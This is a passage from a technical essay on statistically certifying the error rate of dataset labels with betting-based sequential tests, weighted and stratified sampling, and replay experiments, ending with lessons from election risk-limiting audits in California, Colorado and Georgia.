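Their other main result explains why betting works well when errors are rare. For large samples of a fixed size, the width of a betting interval is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the observations, while the width of the classical interval based on Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the standard deviation. At a 2% error rate, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the betting interval is at most 28% as wide as Hoeffding's. The auditor therefore has a reason to look for a way of drawing labels that makes the observations less variable.

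### Drawing doubtful labels more often

Let Y_i be 1 if item i's label is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and suppose the auditor draws item i with probability q_i. Simply counting the errors would overstate the error rate if the auditor favours doubtful labels. The standard correction divides each result by the item's chance of selection:

W = Y_i / (N q_i)

An item selected with probability 2/N, twice the uniform chance, gets a weight of one half. The average of W over all possible draws is the sum of q_i × Y_i/(N q_i). The q_i cancels, leaving the number of errors divided by N, which is p, so W is unbiased. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) credits Horvitz and Thompson with formalizing the method in 1952.

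The auditor may also have a model that predicts the chance s_i that each label is wrong. The prediction can reduce the variance without introducing bias:

W = s̄ + (Y_i − s_i) / (N q_i)

Here s̄ is the average prediction over the whole set, which the auditor can calculate without any reviews. The second term corrects the model's estimate using the item the reviewer checked. On average the correction equals p − s̄, so W still averages p, however bad the predictions are. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. Its average is known, so subtracting it and adding back the average removes noise without shifting the result. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses this observation to estimate a new model's score on a fixed set of test questions from past models' answers.

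When predictions are accurate, only small differences between the predicted and true errors remain to be corrected. Inaccurate predictions add noise, so Shekhar and colleagues multiply the control variate by a coefficient that the auditor updates after each review. If the predictions are unrelated to the errors, the coefficient moves towards zero and the auditor in effect ignores the predictions. In their simulated audits of 200 transactions, predictions that closely tracked the true errors sharply reduced the number of transactions the auditor had to check.

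For draws with replacement, each draw now multiplies the score by 1 + λ(ε − W). Without replacement, the auditor assigns the probabilities q_i to the undrawn items and compares the errors remaining among them with the number that would remain if the set were exactly at the threshold. The auditor may change both the probabilities and the predictions after every review, but must fix them before the next draw. Stark extends the score to batches drawn with unequal probabilities, which would let an auditor sample whole batches of labels.

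Shekhar and colleagues also show that the ideal sampling probabilities are proportional to the size of each item's error. For labels, this would mean drawing only wrong ones. Every observation would then equal p exactly and the variance would be zero, but the auditor would need to know already which labels are wrong. Their practical version draws in proportion to predicted errors and requires every prediction to be within a known percentage of the truth. That may be possible for sums of money, but a correct label has an error of zero, so its prediction would have to be exactly zero. Preference and safety labels can therefore benefit from the control variate but not from the guarantee that depends on this requirement.

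### How large weights restrict the stake

The score must never become negative, so the stake can be at most 1/(W_max − ε), where W_max is the largest value the observation could take. Under uniform sampling without predictions, W_max is 1, and the limit for a 5% threshold is 1.053, as before. Suppose the auditor thinks some labels are almost certainly correct and draws them at a tenth of the uniform rate. An error on one of them would count as 10, which limits the stake to about 0.1. A correct label then multiplies the score by at most 1.005, and certification takes 598 instead of 59 reviews without an error.

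The restriction applies even if no such error exists, because the auditor has to allow for one. An item with no chance of selection would be worse, because its error could never show up in the sample and the weighted observation would no longer average p.

Mixing in some uniform sampling limits the weights. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses a targeted rule for a share τ of the sampling probability and a uniform rule for the rest. Each item's chance of being sampled is therefore at least 1 − τ times what it would be under uniform sampling. When τ is one half, no weight exceeds 2.

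### A worked example with easy and hard pairs

Suppose a set of 10,000 preference labels covers 9,000 easy pairs, of which 1% are mislabeled, and 1,000 hard pairs, of which 20% are mislabeled. The easy pairs contain 90 errors and the hard pairs 200, so the overall error rate is 2.9%. Under uniform sampling, the variance of one observation is 0.029 × 0.971, or 0.0282.

If the auditor uses each stratum's error rate as the prediction for every item in it, the variance becomes

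(w_easy² σ_easy² / q_easy) + (w_hard² σ_hard² / q_hard)

Here w is a stratum's share of the set, σ is the standard deviation of its errors, and q is the share of draws from it. Making q proportional to wσ minimizes the variance. This is the Neyman allocation, which *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. It gives more draws to strata that are large or have more variable errors. If reviews cost more in some strata, q should be proportional to wσ divided by the square root of the cost per review.

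The product wσ is 0.9 × 0.0995, or 0.0895, for the easy pairs and 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, for the hard pairs. The auditor should therefore draw hard pairs about 31% of the time (0.04/0.1295), although they make up only 10% of the set. This reduces the variance to 0.1295², or 0.0168, so an auditor estimating the error rate to a given margin would need about 40% fewer reviews.

The saving is smaller for an auditor who only wants to certify that the rate is below 5%. The table compares the variance with the expected number of reviews at a 5% risk limit, using the best constant stake for each plan and ignoring that the list is finite.

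| Share of draws from hard pairs | Predictions | Variance | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform) | none | 0.0282 | 551 |
| 10% (uniform) | stratum error rates | 0.0249 | 479 |
| 33% | none | 0.0173 | 428 |
| 31% (Neyman) | stratum error rates | 0.0168 | 418 |
| 20% | stratum error rates | 0.0180 | 396 |

The Neyman allocation reduces the variance by 40% but the number of reviews by only 24%. Drawing hard pairs 20% of the time gives a higher variance than the Neyman allocation but requires fewer reviews.

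This is because the auditor now draws easy pairs less often than their share of the set, so each one has a weight of 1.3. With the best stake for each plan, an error on an easy pair cuts the score to 33% of its previous value under the Neyman allocation, compared with 58% under uniform sampling. The score is a product, and variance alone doesn't capture how much a rare, large loss reduces it. If the true error rate is very close to the threshold, the stakes are small, so no single loss matters much and nearly all of the saving in variance becomes a saving in labels checked.

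The example also assumes that the auditor knows both error rates. If the auditor swapped them, predicting 20% for easy pairs and 1% for hard ones, the variance under uniform sampling would be 0.0379, compared with 0.0282 without predictions. The guarantee would still hold, but the audit would take longer than if it used no predictions.

Studies of estimation also find that targeted sampling does not always help. Hait warns that an allocation with low variance can still widen a sequential interval if its largest weight is high. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which is about testing causal claims about how AI models work internally, reports that the largest weight multiplies the width of Hoeffding-type intervals, which can make adaptive sampling slower than ordinary sampling. Betting intervals reduce this penalty because they adapt to the observed variance.

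In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations with 500 questions, betting intervals needed far more questions under their targeted sampling rule than under uniform sampling, even when the rule was given the true chance of a correct answer to each question. When the rule had to rely on predictions instead, uniform sampling with betting remained competitive in all five synthetic settings. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) studies items that arrive in a stream, where the analyst decides whether to request each true label. Its intervals were usually narrowest when the chance of requesting a label was almost the same for every item, regardless of how uncertain the model was.

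These studies measured interval widths, mostly on artificial data, so they don't settle how well targeted sampling would work in a threshold test on real labels. They support starting with uniform sampling and adding predictions as a control variate, which leaves the weights at 1. Oversampling doubtful labels is worth adding when the strata clearly differ, as in the example, and a moderate amount is then safer than the full Neyman allocation.

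### Testing each stratum and multiplying the scores

An auditor can also avoid weights altogether by drawing uniformly within each stratum and keeping a separate score for each. The difficulty is that a bad set can have its errors in many different places. In the example, a 5% overall rate could mean 5.6% errors among easy pairs and none among hard ones, no errors among easy pairs and 50% among hard ones, or anything in between that satisfies

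0.9 × e_easy + 0.1 × e_hard = 0.05

The auditor must rule out every such split. For each one, the auditor tests whether the error rate is at least e_easy on the easy pairs and at least e_hard on the hard pairs, then multiplies the two scores. The set passes once the product for every split has reached 20 at some point in the audit.

Multiplication is valid because draws from different strata are independent. If both stratum hypotheses are true, each new factor averages at most 1 given everything seen so far, whichever stratum it comes from, so the product is a test supermartingale. Testing many splits doesn't increase the risk of passing a bad set, because a set passes only if the product for every split reaches 20. If the set is bad, at least one split has rates no higher than the true ones in both strata, and the product for that split has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

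*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) introduced the search over splits for elections, so that officials could audit a statewide contest across counties with different voting equipment. It used R. A. Fisher's method to combine the evidence from different strata. Stark found that multiplying scores makes much better use of weak evidence. If each of ten strata has a score of 2, the product is 1,024, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.84 for the same evidence.

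*Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) compares the product with the simpler approach of bounding each stratum separately and adding the bounds. Separate bounds require a score of at least 20 in each stratum, and more once the auditor corrects for using several bounds, whereas the product can rule out a split when two strata score only 4.5 each. In the paper's simulated election audits, the product nearly always needed fewer ballots, except with one type of stake that was the same for every split.

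The stake should depend on the split. Reviews of hard pairs provide no evidence against a split with 3.3% errors among easy pairs and 20% among hard ones, because the true rate for hard pairs is 20%. When testing this split, the auditor should stake nothing on hard pairs and rely on the easy pairs for evidence. For a split with 50% errors among hard pairs, a few dozen reviews of hard pairs would be enough to reject it. Spertus and colleagues compared ways of setting the stakes, using two strata of 200 ballots each. When every split had the same stake, the sample reached the cap of 400 ballots. Dividing the splits into ten groups, each with its own stake, reduced the average sample to 92 ballots. The average was 57 with 100 groups and 55 with 500, but computing time rose from 2 seconds with ten groups to 99 seconds with 500.

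The auditor may choose the next stratum based on all the results so far, but the best choice for one split can be the worst for another. With two strata, choosing separately for each split can require up to twice as many reviews, because the auditor must collect every sample chosen for any split. In the simulations, alternating between strata usually did about as well as a rule that kept targeting the split with the lowest score.

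If the auditor knew the true error rates and took a fifth of the draws from hard pairs, the split that takes longest to rule out would have about 2.7% errors among easy pairs and 25% among hard pairs. Ruling it out would take about 396 reviews on average, the same number the best weighted plan in the table needs. Spertus and colleagues find that stratifying helps most when the strata differ greatly and the overall error rate is close to the threshold. When the strata are similar, having to rule out more splits can cancel the gain.

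Passing this test certifies only the overall error rate. The example set could pass at 5% even if a fifth of its hard pairs have wrong labels. An owner who wants to report on every stratum needs intervals that hold for all of them together, but drawing the overall conclusion from those intervals takes more reviews. Hait calculates that with J equally large and equally variable strata, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as one from a single pooled sample. With ten strata, reaching the same conclusion about the whole set would therefore take at least ten times as many reviews.

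## Replay experiments on data with known errors

Dataset builders rarely check labels in the ways described so far. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They rated the quality control good or excellent in most cases and subpar in 30%. Builders who estimated an error rate tended to check too few labels to support a conclusion. Most builders settled disagreements between annotators by majority vote, and only three datasets used a probabilistic model. In their work on acceptance sampling, Klie and colleagues came across only a few papers that reported an error rate, and none of them gave a margin of error.

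The survey also lists estimated label error rates for well-known datasets: 5.8% for ImageNet (labelled photographs), 6.1% for the CoNLL 2003 test set, 23.9% for TACRED (relations between people and organizations), and up to 30% for GoEmotions (emotions in short texts). By these estimates, all four would exceed a 5% threshold.

Several research teams have tested better methods by replay. They take a label set that someone has already corrected, hide the corrections, and let a simulated auditor uncover them in random order. Repeating this many times shows how many reviews a method needs and how often its conclusion is wrong. A replay does not measure how human reviewers behave, because the reference labels already exist and the simulated auditor never makes a mistake.

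### Accepting or rejecting a batch

An acceptance plan uses two error rates instead of one threshold. The owner finds the lower rate acceptable and the higher rate unacceptable. Klie and colleagues tried a relaxed setting, with rates of 2% and 5%, and a strict one, with rates of 1% and 3%. The relaxed plans allow a 5% chance of rejecting a set at the acceptable rate and a 20% chance of accepting one at the unacceptable rate. The strict plans lower these chances to 1% and 10%. The researchers ran each plan 1,000 times on IMDB, where 499 of 24,799 labels are wrong (2.0%), and on CoNLL 2003, where 217 of 3,380 sentences contain an error (6.4%).

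The table gives the average number of reviews. A two-stage plan takes a second sample only if the first contains too many errors to accept the set and too few to reject it.

| Plan | IMDB, relaxed | IMDB, strict | CoNLL 2003, relaxed | CoNLL 2003, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sample | 305 | 682 | 278 | 585 |
| Two stages, both checked in full | 350 | 758 | 314 | 720 |
| Two stages, second one cut short after too many errors | 348 | 683 | 185 | 361 |
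| One label at a time, no cap | 620 | 627 | 92 | 92 |
| One label at a time, capped | 155 | 462 | 98 | 92 |
| Estimating the rate to within 2 points (relaxed) or 1 point (strict) | 260–501 | 992–1,993 | 288–443 | 803–1,389 |

The last row shows ranges because the required sample depends on the error rate the auditor assumes beforehand.

The uncapped plan's 620 reviews on IMDB in the relaxed setting look odd, because Wald's formulas predict about 110 for a set with 2% errors. The same formulas predict about 83 for CoNLL 2003, fairly close to the replay's 92. The 620 may therefore come from how the study adapted Wald's test to finite batches. If so, the cap matters less than the IMDB result suggests.

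A betting test with the best stake, a 5% threshold and the same 20% risk would certify IMDB after about 134 reviews on average, close to the capped plan's 155. Lowering the risk to 5% raises this to about 249. In the strict setting, with a 3% threshold and a 10% risk, a betting test would need about 1,210 reviews, compared with 462 for the capped plan. But IMDB's error rate lies between the two rates of the strict setting, so the capped plan accepts the set in some runs and rejects it in others. The betting audit would continue until it had enough evidence to certify.

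Acceptance plans require much less review than betting audits for bad sets, because they can reject. On CoNLL 2003, a betting audit with a 5% threshold would usually continue until the reviewer had checked about 2,600 sentences and found 169 errors (5% of the set). An owner who expects many bad sets should therefore add a rule for giving up early, like the one in Lindeman and Stark's election audit.

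The fixed and two-stage plans also have stronger guarantees than the capped one-at-a-time plan, because they use the exact probabilities for drawing without replacement, while the capped plan relies on an approximation.

### Estimating the error rate to within two points

Lin and colleagues replayed audits on four label sets with the harder goal of a 95.5% confidence sequence that extends no more than 2 points either side of the estimate. Besides the Kenyan wildlife records, they used CIFAR-10N, in which crowdworkers labelled small photographs; ReImageNet, a corrected version of ImageNet's validation labels; and CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of CoNLL 2003 that they audited word by word. They ran each method 100 times on each set, with up to 5,000 reviews per run.

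The ATLAS method divides the labels into strata, such as all the records submitted as "zebra", and predicts the error rate in each one. It starts by assuming that half the labels are wrong and updates its predictions after every review. The predictions serve as a control variate and, in the targeted version, also guide the choice of stratum to sample. Thirty per cent of the sampling probability remains uniform, which limits the weights.

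The table compares the median number of reviews with the figures for two other methods. The earlier method, the prior–posterior ratio, rules out an error rate once the reviews have made it much less plausible than it was at the start. The fixed-size benchmark is a normal approximation that assumes the auditor already knows the true variance and looks at the result only once. The error rates for the first two sets follow from that benchmark.

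| Label set | Labels | Error rate | Prior–posterior ratio | ATLAS, uniform draws | ATLAS, targeted draws | Fixed-size benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 33,403 | about 18% | 4,021 | 814 | 603 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 | about 17% | 4,035 | 980 | 790 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet | 30,908 | 8.1% | 2,216 | 1,539 | 1,394 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL | 301,353 | 1.2% | 435 | 293 | 281 | 119 |

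Targeting accounts for a small part of the drop from 4,021 reviews to 603 on the Kenyan data. When the researchers replaced the predictions with a constant 50%, ATLAS needed 2,450 reviews. Using the real predictions with uniform draws reduced this to 814, and adding targeting reduced it to 603. The largest relative saving came from learning that some species labels are much less reliable than others.

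Predictions helped less on ReImageNet, probably because it has 964 strata. An audit of 1,500 labels averages fewer than two reviews per stratum, too few to learn much about any of them. ATLAS needed roughly twice as many reviews as the fixed-size benchmark on ReImageNet and CleanCoNLL. Much of that difference comes from allowing the audit to stop at any time. ATLAS needed fewer reviews than the benchmark, which does not use strata, on the other two datasets.

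The replay also tested two versions of the method that Shekhar and colleagues designed for financial audits. One draws labels in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong. It needed more than 5,000 reviews in at least half the runs on the Kenyan data and CIFAR-10N, as expected from the earlier argument about large weights. The other draws uniformly and uses a control variate. It took 2,016 reviews on the Kenyan data and 233 on CleanCoNLL, fewer than ATLAS, but a quarter of its CleanCoNLL runs had not reached the target after 5,000.

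### Checking an AI judge against human votes

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replay to an audit of preference labels among those described here, in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. They took 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and asked the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to pick a winner in each. Their method, AAELI, estimates how often the model's choice matches the human vote. Agreement was about 62%, so the error rate was about 38% if the model's choices are treated as the original labels and the votes as the reference labels.

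In the simulation, comparisons arrive one at a time. For each one, the program receives the judgments of three cheaper AI judges, sets a probability of looking up the human vote, and then draws at random to decide whether to do so. It uses about a fifth of the votes overall. AAELI needed about 870 votes to get an interval of plus or minus 5 points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. AAELI needed about 1,970 votes to narrow the interval to plus or minus 3.5 points, and no other method reached that precision within the budget.

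A fixed sample of about 360 votes would also give a margin of 5 points by the usual normal approximation, without AI judges. The auditor would have to choose that sample size in advance and look at the result only once.

This experiment estimates a rate instead of testing a threshold, and it treats the comparisons as independent draws from an endless stream, so it is still not an audit of a finished preference set. The confidence sequence is exact under that assumption, but the proof that the method uses human votes as efficiently as possible holds only for large samples. Each reference label is also a single visitor's vote, and another visitor might have voted differently. None of the replays in this section tests whether the error rate of a set of human preference labels, such as HH-RLHF, is below a threshold.

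### How much targeted review adds

In both studies, improving how the interval was calculated saved more reviews than improving the choice of labels to check. With ATLAS, targeting reduced the number of reviews by 26% on the Kenyan data, 19% on CIFAR-10N, 9% on ReImageNet and 4% on CleanCoNLL. On artificial data with uniform sampling, Gao and colleagues' calculation needed 36% fewer human labels than a standard method for combining predictions and human labels. That saving reflects differences in both how their calculation uses the predictions and how it bets. In a separate test, replacing uniform sampling with their learned targeting rule saved 10%.

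The number of human labels an audit needs also depends on how the auditor chooses items for review. In the artificial data, choosing items whose average AI judge score was close to undecided worked about as well as uniform sampling, and choosing items on which the judges disagreed worked markedly worse. The rule that reduced the number of human labels needed used past reviews to learn where the human answer was hard to predict. Disagreement between AI judges is an obvious way to choose preference pairs for checking, so its poor performance here is a warning, although the result comes from one simulated population.

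Bad predictions can make targeting worse than useless. Lin and colleagues deliberately distorted their predictions on the Kenyan data and compared targeted with uniform draws under each distortion:

| Predictions | Targeted draws | Uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| As learned | 603 | 814 |
| Overconfident (log-odds doubled) | 787 | 854 |
| Very overconfident (log-odds quadrupled) | 1,260 | 883 |
| Ranking of strata reversed for the first 100 reviews | 1,085 | 924 |
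| Ranking reversed throughout | 4,441 | 1,775 |

When the ranking was reversed throughout, 35 of the 100 targeted runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 reviews. Overconfidence did much less harm with uniform draws, because the auditor continued to check every kind of label in proportion to its share of the set. Even a temporary mistake in the ranking made targeting waste early reviews that the auditor could have used to learn the right one.

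The auditor's starting guess about the chance that a label is correct matters little unless it is extreme. Guesses between 20% and 80% all led to medians between 603 and 631 reviews. The audit took 1,566 reviews if the auditor started by assuming that every label was wrong, and 2,352 if the auditor assumed that every label was right. A supplier's claim of near-perfect labels is therefore a poor starting point for targeting.

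### A margin of error compared with a threshold

The next table gives the expected number of reviews for a threshold audit, which these estimation results don't directly show. To make the results comparable, it uses the earlier formula with a 5% risk limit, uniform draws, no predictions and the best stake for the true error rate. The calculation ignores that the lists are finite. The two columns are for thresholds 2 and 5 percentage points above the true error rate.

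| Label set | Error rate | Published estimation result | Threshold 2 points above | Threshold 5 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCoNLL | 1.2% | 281 for ±2 points | 355 | 95 |
| ReImageNet | 8.1% | 1,394 for ±2 points | 1,275 | 240 |
| CIFAR-10N | about 17% | 790 for ±2 points | 2,260 | 390 |
| Kenyan wildlife | about 18% | 603 for ±2 points | 2,330 | 400 |
| DeepSeek's choices on Chatbot Arena | about 38% | 870 for ±5 points | 3,570 | 580 |

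A threshold test needs fewer reviews than a narrow estimate when the set's true error rate is well below the threshold. If the rate is only 2 points below, a plain test needs about as many reviews as an estimate to within 2 points, or more. On CIFAR-10N and the Kenyan data, it would need far more than ATLAS did, because the plain test doesn't use strata. Adding the same control variate should shorten the threshold test too, but the replay didn't measure by how much.

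On CleanCoNLL, the published figure of 281 reviews is lower than the 355 needed for a threshold 2 points from the true rate. This is possible because an error rate can't be negative, so an interval from 0% to 4% meets the 2-point target even though its upper end is 2.8 points above the true rate.

Few owners would set a threshold of 23% because 18% of their labels were wrong. With a fixed threshold of 5%, CleanCoNLL would pass after about 139 reviews and IMDB after about 249. Every other set in these replays has an error rate above 5%, so its audit would usually end in full relabelling. None of the sets has an error rate between 2% and 5%, where a 5% audit is valuable but can be expensive, so cost estimates for that range still depend on the formulas.

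### Harder questions and model-based answers

Lin and colleagues also estimated scores that depend on which labels are wrong. Estimating the Kenyan biodiversity score to within 5% of its value took a median of 1,625 reviews with targeting and 2,550 without. Estimating the average accuracy of the three least accurate labels in CIFAR-10N to within 5% took 3,850 reviews with targeting and 6,550 without. Targeting helps more with these scores because many labels hardly affect them. Even so, an owner who cares about the worst categories should expect to need several times as many reviews as an overall error rate requires.

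The researchers then tried a method for the biodiversity score that needs fewer reviews. It replaces the betting score with a Bayesian model of how errors occur, in which reviews of one group of records also inform the estimates for related groups. The auditor computes an interval after 100 reviews and every 25 reviews after that, and stops when the interval is narrow enough. The median audit took 250 reviews with targeting and 500 with random draws.

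When sampling stopped, the interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 runs under each sampling rule, close to the nominal 95.5%. But only 71 runs with targeting and 53 with random draws had the true score inside every interval computed along the way. Runs with random draws took longer, so they produced more intervals that could be wrong.

This is acceptable for an auditor who stops when the interval is narrow enough. But a certifying auditor stops when the whole interval lies below the threshold, and so stops early precisely when an interval is wrongly low. Certification therefore requires the whole-path figures, which show that this model's 95.5% can't serve as a risk limit for an auditor who checks repeatedly.

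The betting intervals have an exact guarantee that covers every interval in a run together. On the Kenyan error rate, every interval through 5,000 reviews contained the true rate in 94 of 100 targeted runs and 98 of 100 uniform runs. The lowest count for an ATLAS interval was 89, for uniform draws on CleanCoNLL, where the researchers estimated the F1 score, a standard measure of how accurately a dataset marks names. If the true chance of a miss were 4.5%, the chance of 11 or more misses in 100 runs would be only about 0.5%. The paper reports dozens of such counts, so one bad result may be luck, but it may also be due to a mistake in the code. The guarantee doesn't cover a program that departs from the theorem, and a replay on data with known errors is a good way to look for such mistakes before a real audit.

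### Building a label set to a stated error limit

An audit tests a label set that already exists. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, instead build a set that meets an error limit, using AI labels where they are reliable and expert labels elsewhere. Their method, PAC labelling, works as follows:

1. An AI model labels every item and attaches an uncertainty score to each label.
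2. Experts label a random sample.
3. For each possible uncertainty cut-off, the sample gives an upper bound on the errors among AI labels up to that cut-off, as a share of the whole set.
4. Experts label every item at or above the lowest cut-off whose bound exceeds the limit, and the AI labels below it stay.

The bounds cover many cut-offs but need no correction for multiple tests. Raising the cut-off can only add errors, so there is a single cut-off where the true error first exceeds the limit. The method keeps too many AI labels only if the bound at that cut-off is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time if each bound has 95% confidence.

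The experiments used data that already had expert labels and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labelled the texts, and an older image classifier labelled ImageNet. The error limit was 5%.

| Label set | Error rate of the AI labels alone | Share of items that needed no expert | Final error rate, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
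| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation in headlines | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

The saving depends more on how well the uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones than on the overall error rate. The AI labels for misinformation were more accurate than those for ImageNet but saved far fewer expert labels. For political bias, combining GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and learning which to trust on each article raised the share of articles that needed no expert to 42%, compared with 14% and 8% for the two models separately.

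Candès and colleagues also tried keeping every AI label whose stated uncertainty was below 10%, without checking a sample. The error rate was 10.1% for global warming, 7.1% for misinformation and 3.0% for political bias, where this method also saved slightly more expert labels than PAC labelling. An unchecked cut-off can therefore do better or much worse than PAC labelling, and the owner doesn't find out which happened because no sample is checked.

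The guarantee is exact for the label sets in the table because its bounds come from a betting method. Unlike a sequential audit, the method fixes the size of the checking sample in advance. For protein structures, where error is measured as a distance instead of as right or wrong, the researchers used a normal approximation that is valid only for large samples. With a limit of 0.36, the 95th percentile of the final error was 0.367, so slightly more than 5% of the runs exceeded the limit.

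*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) offers a different guarantee. Its method, Conformal Labeling, accepts some AI labels and limits the expected share of them that are wrong. With a limit of 10%, it accepted 72.8% of one classifier's ImageNet labels, and on average 9.98% of the accepted labels were wrong. If experts labelled the rest correctly, about 7.3% of the whole set would be wrong. The method needs labelled items from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, and the image experiments used 1,000.

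The 10% limit applies to the average over repeated uses. The average was 9.98%, so many single runs probably exceeded 10%. PAC labelling limits the chance that any one finished set exceeds its limit, which is closer to what a risk limit guarantees.

PAC labelling could also repair a set that fails its audit for less than the cost of full relabelling. Candès and colleagues mention that the cheap labels can come from crowdworkers as well as AI models. An owner could score how doubtful each original label is, draw a fresh sample, and have experts relabel only the most doubtful part of the set. Allowing 2.5% risk for the audit and 2.5% for the repair would keep the chance of approving a set whose error rate is over the limit to at most 5%.

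## What election audits show about records and procedure

In the previous section's replays, the list of labels was complete, nobody could change a label after the draws began, and no item was missing. A real audit has to create these conditions. Election officials have had to do so for paper ballots since 2008, and their experience shows that an audit can fail even when its mathematics is sound.

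### California and Colorado

The four California pilots of 2008 used a risk limit of 25%, and all four confirmed the reported result. The table gives the figures from Hall and colleagues. Measure A needed a two-thirds majority, so its margin is calculated from that threshold.

| Contest | Ballots cast | Margin | Ballots counted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin County, Measure A | 6,157 | 5.1% | 4,336 |
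| Yolo County, Measure W | 36,418 | 51.4% | 2,585 |
| Marin County, Measure B | 121,295 | 19.1% | 3,347 |
| Santa Cruz County, supervisor | 26,655 | 9.6% | 7,105 |

The audit of Measure B required fewer ballots than the audit of Measure A, although Measure B's contest was twenty times as large. Like the audit of Measure A, an audit of a small label set with an error rate near the threshold would cover much of the set.

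Counting ballots was often the easier part of an audit. The Measure A count cost $1,501, or 35 cents a ballot. In Yolo County, four people counted five batches in about four hours, but preparing the exported election data and calculating the risk took considerably longer. For Measure B, the county's software could not report separate vote totals for each deck of postal ballots, so the auditors had to assume that a deck could contain the largest possible error, which made the sample bigger.

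Colorado's first statewide audits, in 2017, covered only contests within a single county because the state's audit software treated every contest as if it lay within one county (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, 2018). After the November 2026 audit, the state reported that it had never found a discrepancy caused by faulty voting equipment (The Denver Focal, *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026). Texas began its first mandatory audit the same month. Officials there count 16 states that use the process (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026).

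### Why Georgia's full count did not limit the risk

After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia officials counted about five million ballots by hand and announced that a risk-limiting audit had confirmed Joe Biden's win. The Carter Center (2021), which observed the count, also calls it a risk-limiting audit. A complete and accurate hand count would be a risk-limiting audit with a risk limit of zero, but Stark (2024) argues in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* that Georgia's count did not qualify. He found no evidence of widespread fraud or of a wrong outcome, but concluded that the counts could not show the outcome was right.

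In Fulton County, which includes much of Atlanta, counting teams wrote each batch's totals on a paper sheet, and other workers typed them into a database. The state posted images of 1,927 sheets from the county, but the statewide spreadsheet exported from that database had only 1,916 rows for Fulton. Stark identified eleven sheets, with more than 3,900 votes, missing from the audit's totals. Adding them would have widened Biden's lead by about 700 votes, but the omitted votes amounted to a third of the statewide margin of just under 12,000. Comparing the number of sheets with the number of rows would have revealed the omission.

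The count also lacked an independent inventory of ballots. In an interview, Stark said that Georgia had "skipped step zero" because counties relied on the voting system for the number of ballots (Rosenfeld 2020, *Georgia's Hand Count of 2020 ballots was No Risk-Limiting Audit*). During the count, officials found thousands of ballots that the original totals had missed. Stark considered accounting for every ballot a basic step that should have come before any audit.

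His other objections would apply even to a perfect count. State law did not let the audit change the reported outcome, so it could not have corrected a wrong one. Most voters had used touchscreen machines that print the ballot, and a hand count can't show whether the printout matches what the voter chose. Appel and Stark (2020) describe an experiment in *Evidence-Based Elections* in which such machines were set to misprint one vote on every ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed.

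Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, attributed the differences between the audit and the original count to human counting error, citing a study that found error rates of up to 2% in hand counts. Counting error could explain small differences within a batch, but not missing sheets.

### Drawing single items instead of batches

Many election audits count whole batches, such as all the ballots from one precinct. This requires examining more ballots because the number of batches an audit needs is roughly the same whatever their size. Appel and Stark note that an audit using batches of 500 ballots has to examine about 500 times as many ballots as one that draws them individually.

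*Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark) presents ONEAudit, a method that lets auditors sample individual ballots even when the voting system reports only batch totals. It assigns every ballot in a batch the batch's average vote. If a precinct reported 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, each ballot counts as a net 0.8 votes for Alice. Auditors compare each ballot they draw with that average. The method is valid because the total overstatement of a candidate's lead depends only on the vote totals, not on how the votes are spread over individual ballots.

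Stark estimated the sample sizes for two contests at a 5% risk limit, assuming the reported totals were correct:

| | California, president, 2020 | Georgia, secretary of state, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 28.7% | 9.2% |
| Ballot cards that officials actually counted | about 178,000 | more than 231,000 |
| Expected sample, whole batches | 26,700 | 103,300 |
| Expected sample, ONEAudit | 70 | 1,380 |
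| Expected sample, single ballots without batch totals | 72 | 700 |

California's officials carried out the fixed 1% tally, which does not limit risk. Georgia described its 2022 count as a risk-limiting audit, but Stark disputes that too. The last row shows that nearly all the saving comes from drawing single ballots. In Georgia, ONEAudit did worse than the simpler method, which Stark attributes to a poorly tuned test.

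An auditor of labels should therefore draw individual labels, not whole files from an annotator. ONEAudit's averages would not help, because its invented records match the totals but many differ from the ballots they represent. Ek and colleagues point out that this makes the method unsuitable for audits that count mismatches. A label audit counts mismatches, so it needs the original label linked to each item.

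### The record and the list

In elections, a compliance audit checks whether the paper ballots are fit to audit. Appel and Stark's version compares the number of ballots sent to each polling place with the numbers cast, spoiled and left blank. It also checks voters' eligibility, the seals on ballot boxes and the logs of who had access to them. Without these checks, an audit may confirm a wrong result or even overturn a correct one.

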